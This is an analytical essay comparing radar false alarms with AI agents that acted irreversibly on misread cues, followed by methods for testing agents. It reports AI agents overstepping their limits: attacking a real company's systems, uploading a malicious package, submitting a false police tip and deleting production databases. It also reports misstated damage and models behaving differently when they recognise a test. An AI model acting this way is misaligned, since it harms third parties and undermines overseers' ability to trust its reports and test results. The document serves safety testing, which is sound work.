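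Some alarms ended because a person knew something that was not built into the system. At Thule, that person was Brainerd Holmes, an engineer who had worked on the radar. TIME's *Reaching for the Moon* relates that he listened to a description of the signals over the telephone and realised that they came from the moon. Radar pulses take about 2.6 seconds to travel there and back. If a radar sends 30 pulses a second, it will send about 77 more before the echo returns. Software that pairs the echo with the latest pulse will place the moon less than 5,000 km away. Varying the interval between pulses exposes the error, because the moon's apparent distance then jumps while a real missile's does not.

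Petrov was also trained as an engineer and had spent weeks debugging the main computer. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command who had met him, thought nobody had conditioned him to accept a computer's assessment as final. This is encouraging, but a safeguard can't easily rely on having someone like Petrov on duty, since he was covering for a sick colleague that night. Some people on the Gettysburg also had doubts, but they either could not stop the firing or did not try.

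The comparison can't show how much each factor contributed, because they tend to occur together. The nuclear warnings passed through people at several layers of command, and an unjustified response could have killed millions, so everyone had reason to hesitate. At sea and around Gaza, waiting was the more dangerous choice if the threat was real. Still, the evidence is most direct that a different kind of sensor helped, since that was the stated reason for calling off the alerts in 1980.

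### Why the cases give no error rate

These cases show how false triggers can arise, but not how often they do. A false alarm that somebody cancels usually leaves no public trace, while a crew's death leads to an inquiry. Suppose 1% of false triggers kill someone, and the public hears about every fatal case but only 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 false triggers, 100 fatal and 99 harmless cases become known. Anyone who generalized from the known cases would conclude that about half of all false triggers are fatal.

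Secrecy makes the record of false alarms even less complete. The public learned of Petrov's alarm only in the 1990s, and the National Security Archive notes that false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 stayed virtually unknown for many years. Blair wrote that failures of the US warning system continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. If a false alarm had led to an all-out nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write about it, so a record containing only alarms that ended harmlessly is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

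The cases that do become known tend to be exaggerated as they are retold. The National Security Archive writes that officers quickly understood the Thule warning to be false, but in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, the radar reports dozens of missiles and NORAD goes to its highest alert. A book quoted by Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960* says crews fuelled missiles for 20 minutes, and calls the radar White Alice, which was a military communications network in Alaska. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the warning's certainty as 99.9%. This would be a good example of high confidence in an object the software had no category for, but TIME's much earlier account doesn't include the figure.

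Good sources can differ on how close a call was. Brzezinski told his story about the 1979 warning to Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary and included it in his memoirs. NORAD officers told a senator that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. Both accounts may be true, since the officers' doubts may not have reached the White House in time.

Recent losses are also often unusable as examples because the available reports do not establish a cause. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es in March 2026, but U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gives no cause. Another US aircraft shot down an F-16 in December 2026, and The Daily News' *‘Incorrect targeting’ cited in US jet crash* (2026) reports that the investigation is still under way. The Navy took almost a year to publish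 its findings about the Gettysburg.

In *Test Report for AN/FPS-124 Field Testing of False Reports Study*, Mattisinko (1992) counted every false report from an unattended air-surveillance radar on Barter Island, Alaska, to measure how often they occurred. In spring and summer, the radar averaged 41 false reports per scan, with a peak of 78, against a permitted 15. Most came from birds. The software sometimes joined detections of different flocks into a single track with an apparent speed of up to 600 knots. Detecting two flocks 3.7 km apart, 12 seconds after one another, is enough to produce that speed. Migrating birds with a strong tailwind also exceeded the 60-knot minimum for a report.

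Engineers changed the software so that certain slow-moving detections could no longer start a track, and they made other adjustments. False reports fell below two per scan. Raising the minimum speed to 90 knots left only eight bird tracks in six hours, but it could also hide a slow helicopter. The testers then towed a small metal sphere past the radar to check that it could still detect real targets, and the radar met the specification.

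The same trial also shows how hard it is to measure a rare trigger. Radio interference could also produce false targets, and the testers wanted to know whether the new software prevented them. In a week of recording, such interference appeared for two minutes, none of it while the old software was running. Mattisinko concluded that there was too little data to tell and recommended further tests in which the engineers would control the interference.

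## Incidents in which AI agents acted irreversibly on a misread cue

Investigators of AI agents often have a log of everything the system received and did, which the Patriot inquiries lacked. Only one of the five incidents below has good evidence of a spurious feature. In that incident, an agent attacked a real company because its name matched that of a fictional one, and the developer replayed the log with parts of the input changed. In three others, the main fault was that nothing kept the agent from acting on live systems. The trigger for the fifth is unknown.

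### A real company with a fictional company's name

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player has to extract hidden information from a target machine. The target was a fictional company's chat application, and the hidden information was a user's name. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but they didn't list the systems it was allowed to attack. The model did have access, because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

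The model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the name. It then looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name, whose web application it could reach. It noted in its reasoning that the website was real, but treated it as part of the exercise. Within about 50 actions it had downloaded every user's email address, and about 50 actions later it deleted a user's account and copied chat histories. It stopped when the site no longer responded. Anthropic discovered the attack later, in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts. The company might be able to restore the account, but it can't undo the copying of the chats.

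The model relied on two cues, the name and its ability to reach the site. Reachability is a reliable cue in a sealed network, where everything a player can reach belongs to the exercise, but it is useless on the open internet, where a player can reach almost any public website. The model had no warning that its surroundings had changed, much like the sailors on the Gettysburg, who did not know that their identification equipment was faulty.

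In four separate runs of the exercise, the model made the same mistake about the same company. The runs may have reinforced one another, because the model found accounts such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for capture the flag) in the real company's system, and Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left them there. Such an account would look like confirmation to a model that already took the site for part of an exercise.

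To find out what the attack depended on, Anthropic restarted the model partway through the transcript and gave it different evidence. The table gives the percentage of reruns in which the model acted against the real site.

| Change to the transcript | Read data only | Changed data, scanned, or tried to get past a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| A registration record of a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
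| A notice from the site that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages fit 48 reruns of each version, in which case the top two rows differ by a single rerun. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model had already identified it as real. When Anthropic interrupted the transcript to ask, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that its own access to the system was authorised. Its error was in judging the company to be a permitted target.

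All these reruns kept the matching name, so they do not isolate its effect. The model found the company by looking for that name, and the company would very probably have escaped under another one. But the model might then have attacked someone else, since the open connection and an unsolved task may have been enough to lead to an attack. In two of the other incidents, models that had lost access to their assigned targets attacked unrelated machines that they could reach and mistook for part of the exercise.

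### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026 another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was working through randomly selected web pages, inventing an example task for each and carrying it out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The model filled in the tip form for a real case. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes the tip as a made-up eyewitness account.

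Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company had been reviewing transcripts since July, at first only those of cybersecurity tests. The police then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

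Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four categories of unintended behaviour, and rates the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. The tip's impact was minimal mostly by luck, because no detective had read it and the police could discard it with almost no harm. A detective who had read it might have questioned an innocent person or given a family false hope, and deleting the record would not have reversed that.

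The form may have been the cue. Most forms on the web are open to any visitor, and an invented entry in a practice form does no harm, so the model may have treated a request for witnesses as something to practise on. But the task already required it to find and carry out an action on each page. It would probably have filled in a library's or a shop's form just as readily, so no feature of the murder page was needed to make it act.

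The instruction not to submit anything "destructive" was also vague. A false tip doesn't destroy anything, so a model could send one and still follow the instruction. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That doesn't fit the tip very well, because the form was open to anyone. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic let the model act on live websites and left it to judge which submissions were harmful.

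### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports his complaint that the agent deleted a database of business contacts although he had told it not to change any code without permission. Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day of the project, during what he called a code and action freeze.

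Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports the agent's explanation that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when database queries came back empty. This would be a good example of a misread cue, because an empty result can mean either that the data are gone or that the query was wrong. However, the only evidence for this explanation is what the agent wrote afterwards.

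The agent also misjudged the damage, telling Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion. He seems to have believed it. But The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that restores earlier versions, including changes to the database. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data.

PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, had a worse loss on 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, sent one command to the cloud provider Railway that deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, who wrote that the same command deleted all the volume-level backups. The outage lasted 30 hours.

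TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent had production-level access. When Crane asked it for an explanation, it wrote that it had assumed the wrong environment scope and guessed instead of checking. Software companies usually keep a test copy of a system beside the production version, and the two can look very similar, so the agent may have confused them. But it could also have guessed wrong without any misleading feature in the input. Tom's Hardware attributes much of the damage to Railway's interface, which wiped the backups along with the database.

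Even this deletion was at least partly reversible. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped to restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, though a full reconstruction would take weeks. The deletion best fits "hard to recover" on Waghmare and Sufi's five-level scale.

A month earlier, OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) recorded a similar loss at DataTalks.Club. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to migrate a server. The agent ran destructive commands in Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from configuration files, and deleted the production systems and their backups. OECD blames overreliance on the agent and a lack of safeguards such as manual review and checked backups.

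Owners notice a deleted database quickly because their software stops working. A false tip or a copied chat history doesn't stop the software, and Anthropic found both only by searching its logs. Public lists of incidents therefore probably overrepresent deletions.

### Sorting the five cases

| Incident | Possible cue | Would the agent have acted without it? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a real company | Matching name, reachable site | Probably not against this company | Misread cue |
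| False police tip | A form open to the public | Probably, on some other page | Missing permission boundary |
| PocketOS | Production taken for a test copy | Uncertain; the agent described a guess | Missing permission boundary |
| DataTalks.Club | None identified | Uncertain | Missing permission boundary |
| Replit | Empty query results | Unknown | Unknown |

A missing boundary contributed to all five incidents, including the attack on the real company. In reruns, one message from the operator prevented that attack every time. Lemkin did give his agent a limit, but as an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had the access to delete the database. That access explains how the agent could delete the data, but its reason for doing so is unclear, so the case stays in the "unknown" group.

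The PocketOS incident is the hardest to classify. If someone replayed its log with the production database clearly labelled and the agent no longer deleted it, the incident would count as a misread cue. Without such a replay, there is good evidence that the agent had excessive access, but it is only a possibility that a misleading feature triggered the deletion.

Like the military cases, these five incidents can't be used to estimate an error rate. Rijo notes that Anthropic's October report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. In the September assessment, the mistake over the company's name occurred in four of roughly 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 35,000. Once the model had found the company, however, it acted against the company in 69% of reruns. The overall rate was low mainly because few runs encountered the cue, so it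 would be a poor forecast for an agent that encounters such cues every day.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

After a deletion, the user often asks the agent why it did it. The answers, such as the one in Live Science's headline on the PocketOS case, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, are weak evidence of the cause. A language model writes its explanation after the event, and the question can shape the answer. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the whole database "without permission during a code and action freeze", and an agent that simply agreed with him would have confessed whatever the cause.

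In Anthropic's interviews with Opus 4.7, the model's answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, the model usually said yes. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Asking only one of these questions would have given a misleading picture of the model's reasons.

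The reasoning a model writes before it acts is a more plausible cause of the action, but it can also mislead. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of the four incidents, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that the internet it was using was simulated. If that belief caused the upload, evidence against it should have made the upload less likely. In reruns, Anthropic added such evidence just before the model committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route.

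In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it corrected this account, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic still trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers more than reruns, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Reruns seem to be better evidence of a cause, since researchers change the suspected cue and measure what the model does. But reruns begin in the middle of a transcript, so the model may partly be continuing its earlier bad behaviour, and another model has to invent the outside systems' replies.

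### How far the comparison with radar goes

The attack on the real company resembles the radar cases in three ways. The input was genuine, since the company existed and its name matched. The interpretation was plausible and would have been right inside a sealed network. And no person had to approve the action that followed.

Opus 4.7 had enough time to check, whereas a Patriot crew had about a minute. The model took nearly a hundred actions between finding the company and deleting the account, and it could have used any of them to check. In reruns of key moments, its reasoning questioned who owned the site or whether it had the authority to act only 1.5% of the time.

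An agent can also ask a question in plain words, whereas a radar's identification query gets back only a coded reply or nothing. The agents at Replit and PocketOS worked for people who could have answered. Opus 4.7 had nobody to ask during its run, but a way to stop might have worked as well. When Anthropic gave another of its models a command for abandoning an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. In a separate incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command didn't work, and the model went on to break into an outside system.

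An AI agent's input is much harder to break into separate features than a radar echo. A fan's echo can be described by a few numbers, such as blade-tip speed and flash rate, which an engineer can vary one at a time. An agent reads open-ended text, and its earlier steps affect how it interprets the next one. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the system outputs from its incident, one by one and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% of them that way during the incident.

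The same sentence can also become less effective within a few turns. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it.

A trained radar classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same echo. When Opus 4.7 was restarted with an identical transcript, it acted against the company in some reruns but did not in others. A trigger for an agent is therefore better understood as a feature that makes an action much more likely, so a single run in which the agent behaves well is weak evidence that the trigger is absent.

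## Testing an AI agent for spurious triggers

To find out whether a word in a folder's name can trigger a deletion, a tester has to compare how often the agent deletes when the name includes the word and when it doesn't. Each version needs repeated runs because agents vary from run to run. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently, and that over two years their reliability has improved much less than their accuracy. With enough runs, the controls from the radar experiments carry over to agents fairly well.

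### Four controls from radar

An agent might search a company's cloud storage for abandoned containers, called buckets, and delete them to save money. If a bucket's access log shows no reads for a year and no running program uses the bucket, that is good evidence that it is abandoned. The word "test" in the bucket's name is a spurious cue, like the folder name "tmp_old".

Radar researchers erased the vehicle to see what a classifier could do with the ground alone. For the agent, the tester removes the evidence that the bucket is abandoned and keeps everything else, including the bucket's name and the request to save money. If the agent still deletes the bucket, it didn't need the evidence. The tester should replace the log with one that shows daily reads by a billing program, because an empty log could itself look like disuse. The daily reads also make deletion clearly wrong, whereas with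 no log at all the name might be the best evidence available.

The tester can also keep the evidence and change only the cue, for example by renaming "ledger-eu" to "test-eu". Any change to the user's wording must be something a user might really write. A useful rule from *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, is that the wording must not ask for the damage outright. The rule allows "Prepare the directory for a clean run", which a careless agent could interpret too broadly, but not an instruction to delete every file in the directory.

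Some buckets are rarely used but not abandoned. A disaster-recovery copy may go unread for years because there has been no disaster, but deleting it would still be wrong. When Shaya left some vehicles out of a radar library, the networks mostly classified them as vehicles that were in it. An agent could similarly classify a recovery copy as abandoned. An agent that can only choose "delete" or "keep" is much like a closed-set classifier, so the tester should let it ask the owner and count how often it does. *DelegationBench* (2026) is a benchmark of when agents should ask before acting.

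Finally, the tester can move the whole task to an unfamiliar setting, such as another cloud provider or a hospital where "test-results" holds patients' blood tests. If the agent does worse there, the tester won't know why, because many things have changed at once. The tester should therefore repeat the other three controls in the new setting.

### Four cells with 500 runs each

Crossing the evidence with the cue gives four cells. The counts in this table are invented.

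| Bucket | "test" in the name | Neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned (no reads for a year) | 470 of 500 deleted (94%) | 455 of 500 deleted (91%) |
| In use (daily reads) | 40 of 500 deleted (8%) | 5 of 500 deleted (1%) |

The bottom row gives the effect of the cue when the evidence is absent:

d = p₁ − p₂ = 40/500 − 5/500 = 7 percentage points

Here p₁ and p₂ are the deletion rates with and without "test" in the name. If the runs are independent, the standard error is

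√(p₁(1 − p₁)/500 + p₂(1 − p₂)/500) = 1.3 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 4.5 to 9.5 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the top row, the difference is 3 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 6.3, so it could be due to chance. This difference matters little because those buckets really are abandoned.

Averages would hide the problem, because the agent makes the right choice in 1,880 of the 2,000 runs, or 94%. If the tester combined the two rows, the word "test" would seem to raise the deletion rate only from 46% to 51%. Only the bottom row shows the eightfold rise in wrong deletions. The tester still needs the top row, because an agent that never deleted anything would get a perfect score in the bottom one.

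The agent should not be deployed if the cue reliably changes how often it deletes buckets in use, as in this example. It also should not be deployed if its rate of wrong deletions is higher than the owner can accept, even if the cue has no effect. For example, an agent that deleted 8% of the buckets in use under either name would show no cue effect, but it would be more dangerous than the agent in the table.

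The number of wrong deletions also depends on how many buckets have each kind of name. Suppose a company has 10,000 buckets in use and 200 of them have "test" in the name. At the rates in the table, the agent would delete 16 of those 200 and 98 of the other 9,800. Removing the effect of the name would prevent only 14 of these 114 deletions. If the buckets have no backups, the five wrong deletions under a neutral name are enough reason to stop and read the transcripts.

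The 500 runs in a cell should also cover many different situations. If a tester runs 50 scenarios ten times each, and the agent nearly always does the same thing within a scenario, the 500 runs give little more information than 50 would. The standard error could then be about three times as large, and the interval would run from about −1 to 15 points. Using the same 50 scenarios with both names recovers some of the lost precision, because the tester can compare the agent's behavior under the two names within each scenario.

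### Irrelevant text and distracting screens

Published experiments suggest which cues are hard for a model to ignore. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested command-line agents with distractors, which invite them to do things the task doesn't require. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to the task, 68% of those that matched the surrounding files, and only 50% of those closely related to the task. Qwen-3.6-35B followed the same pattern. Distractors were also more effective when they appeared beside information the agent needed.

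Many of these agents acted on the distractor and still completed the main task, so a test that scores only task completion would have missed the error.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The more a distracting text resembled the question, the less accurate the models were and the longer they reasoned. Longer distractors didn't lengthen the reasoning, so the models probably reasoned longer because they treated similar text as useful, not because they had more to read. Similarly, the objects that confuse radar target recognition are those close to a known class. A tester who adds random irrelevant text to an agent's input will therefore learn little about the cues that matter most.

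More reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) added irrelevant but meaningful items to pictures and counted how often models mentioned them. One base model mentioned them in 19.0% of its answers, and models trained to reason generally mentioned them more often. Wrong answers mentioned the distractor much more often than correct ones. This doesn't quite prove that the distractor caused the mistakes, since a model that already can't work out the answer may mention anything in the picture. Asking again with the item removed would show whether it caused them.

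Unrelated content can also distract agents that operate a computer through its screen. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) summarises an earlier study, *Caution for the Environment*, which placed such content in four common settings: pop-ups, search, recommendations and chat. Both general and specialised agents were susceptible, even though neither the user nor the agent had bad intentions. Better perception alone didn't consistently help. The earlier study gave the agents only screenshots, so *MIRAGE-Bench* adds pop-ups to the text description of the page that many agents read. It also accounts for the many real pop-ups that disappear when a user clicks elsewhere.

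*ENVS* (2026) introduces OSWorld-Noisy, which imitates a second person using the same desktop while the agent works. Its 153 small programs take notes in a text editor, open dialogs, or occasionally cover or resize the window the agent needs. The test reserves 24 programs for evaluation and 129 for training, so an agent can't pass by memorising the interruptions. *AgentHijack* (2026) includes a more ordinary disturbance, the subtitles that music and video players display on the desktop.

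These tests measure distraction more than irreversible harm. OSWorld-Noisy keeps the original tasks and scoring, and every interruption is recoverable. An agent that clicks the wrong window and then returns to its task can still get full marks. That is reasonable for everyday software, but not if the click has confirmed a deletion. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) automatically searches for screen items that divert agents. The Qwen3-VL models it tests can only left-click, and its results show where the click lands, not what it would have done.

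### Benchmarks for destructive actions

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists irreversible actions taken without confirmation as a separate kind of failure, alongside wrong parameters and destructive side effects. It cites an early benchmark, ToolEmu (2024), in which the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time.

Current agents still fail fairly often. ShellBench, released on 24 November 2026, covers 12 models, 100 everyday tasks and five harnesses (the software that connects a model to tools and files). According to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026), 26,151 of the 53,100 runs met the correctness requirements, and 2,589 of those (9.9%) contained a safety failure. An ordinary benchmark would have counted these 2,589 runs as successes. The 9.9% figure isn't comparable with ToolEmu's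 23.9%, because the tasks and definitions differ. It also includes failures that would be easy to undo.

A benchmark can also make its task too easy. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studies harmless requests on which agents do more than the user authorised. Stating in the prompt what the agent may touch makes scoring clear, but the agent then only has to match its actions to the stated limits. Real users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it. In the storage example, a tester who adds "never delete a bucket that is in use" would be testing a different situation, unless the company plans to give the deployed agent the same instruction.

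Tests should score an agent by what happened to the files and accounts, not by the agent's own report. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) scores tool use by its effects and doesn't need another language model as a judge. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) runs its tests in simulated economies, where a program can check the consequences of a bad decision.

Matched cases help identify what set off each failure, which a failure rate from such a benchmark doesn't show. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) studies whether harmless add-ons, or skills, change how five models behave. It uses 316 matched pairs of benign and harmful requests, covering online tools, computer use and household tasks. The benign requests are needed because a skill that made an agent refuse everything would look safe if tested only on harmful ones.

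### Finding cues that nobody listed

The four-cell test requires a suspected cue. Testers with a long list of possible cues don't have to run a separate experiment for each. They can switch thirty features on and off at random in every run and estimate all thirty effects from the same 2,000 runs. At the usual 5% significance level, one or two of thirty features with no real effect would appear to have one by chance, so testers should check any positive result with new runs.

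Automated search goes beyond the list. A program varies an ordinary scenario, keeps the versions that make the agent more likely to overstep, and varies those again. *SNARE* (2026) uses this kind of adaptive search on coding agents. *Overeager Coding Agents* borrows from mutation testing, in which programmers make small changes to a program to check whether its tests catch them.

Search works best when each step towards the trigger raises the rate of bad actions a little. It can easily miss a trigger that does nothing until several conditions coincide, as the sun, high clouds and the satellite's position probably did in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. If a trigger needs ten features together and each is present in half the runs, all ten will coincide in only about two of 2,000 runs. Search can also drift towards scenarios that no user would create, so a realism rule like the one in *VeriHarm-Bench*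 is important.

Language models can write test cases much faster than people. A model asked for names that suggest disposable storage will offer "scratch", "demo", "old" and hundreds more. But it is likely to miss cues that seldom appear in text, such as one company's naming habits. If it belongs to the same family as the agent, it may also overlook the same things the agent does. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran into a similar limit when a language model proposed names for unknown objects in pictures.

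Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal activity instead of waiting for a bad action. In one Anthropic method, an investigator uses interpretability tools to read the model's internal states alongside a transcript, and a judge model rates from 1 to 10 how strongly a given state influenced what the model did. This could reveal that an agent has classed a bucket as disposable before it writes anything. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents the model usually lacks, and someone has to recognise what an internal state represents. A state may also be present without affecting the action, so researchers can run a paired test inside the network by changing the state and watching what the model does.

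Real logs contain cues that testers would be unlikely to invent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how a team at OpenAI replayed real conversations by cutting them off after a user's message and having a new model write the next response. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half with GPT-5.4 or an earlier release, replay usually predicted the direction of the change. Where the team could compare replay with prompts chosen for their difficulty, replay was right in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13.

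A tester can search for triggers by taking logs in which an agent deleted something, removing one item at a time, and replaying the decision. If removing a particular file name stops most of the deletions, that name was part of the trigger, even if nobody had suspected it. The tester can also insert a rare cue into thousands of ordinary logs to learn how it affects the agent's decisions, without waiting for it to occur.

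Replay misses cues that first appear after release, and its frequency estimates can be far off. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay and the real environment, not from changes in what users asked. The method also replays only one response at a time, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps between a misleading cue and a deletion.

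Past incidents are another source of test cases. OpenAI built adversarial tests from a long-running model's failures and found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in deployment. Tests based on real incidents are realistic, but they cover only triggers that have already caused trouble.

### Whether simulated tools are realistic enough

Testers usually simulate an agent's tools, because it would be reckless to let the agent delete a company's real data. The agent may then behave differently because the simulated tools don't work like real ones. If a simulated delete command reports success but leaves the file in place, an agent that checks its work will find the file still there. *CAREFUL-Bench* cites an audit that compared 34 state-changing tools from four benchmarks with their descriptions. ToolEmu's reviewers judged that only 68.8% of the failures it had identified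 were real-world risks.

Williams and colleagues show that simulations of an agent's tools can be made much more realistic. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with its coding agent, and had a language model imitate the tools' replies. A second model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the date of the session, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services.

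That is strong evidence for this setting, but few testers have such good records. The sessions came from a subset for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. The judge was also based on GPT-5.4, the language model that ran the simulator. The agent under test may detect things that the judge missed.

A simpler way to test the storage agent is to open a separate account with a real cloud provider, fill it with worthless data and let the agent delete the data. The commands and error messages are then real, although the company is still invented. This doesn't work for messages to strangers or posts on public websites, because a realistic test needs real people to read them.

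### When the agent recognises the test

Models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on whether they could do this from transcripts, drawn from a set of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The models were asked directly, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of what they notice unprompted.

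A model can easily tell traditional tests from real conversations. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. It seems to have relied mainly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

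Some signs of a test are themselves spurious. Li and colleagues found that judges from every model family considered real sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 less test-like than those written by other models. The judges' average score for "this is a test" was 0.41 for Claude's sessions, 0.53 for GPT's and 0.60 for Gemini's. The model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. An agent might therefore mistake a real task for a test because of another model's writing style.

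An agent's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety testing only if it changes what the agent does, and the evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports on six models that met warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose made a large one. Naming the wrong purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from naming the right one.

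Claude Fable 5.2 seems to be more sensitive. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a paired test in an environment that tempts a model to cheat. In one version, the prompt began with the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The model cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and in 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. The result needn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures.

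Anthropic's own figures for late 2026 are consistent with this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which the model's internal states linked an awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The rate was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because without an estimate a reader can't tell whether the real risk is higher or lower than the audit suggests.

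Newer models sometimes mention tests less often than older ones. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found explicit remarks about alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may just mention them less. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it studied distinguish tests from deployment internally at some layers, so the fact that a model doesn't mention a test is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being in a test too often.

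A paired test gives partial protection against an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the storage agent is more careful in tests, and its wrong deletions are half as frequent as in real use, with or without the word "test". The true rates would then be 16% and 2%, instead of the measured 8% and 1%. The tester would still find that the word multiplies wrong deletions by eight, but would underestimate the damage by half. If the agent deletes nothing when it recognises a test, the tester would miss both the damage and the word's effect.

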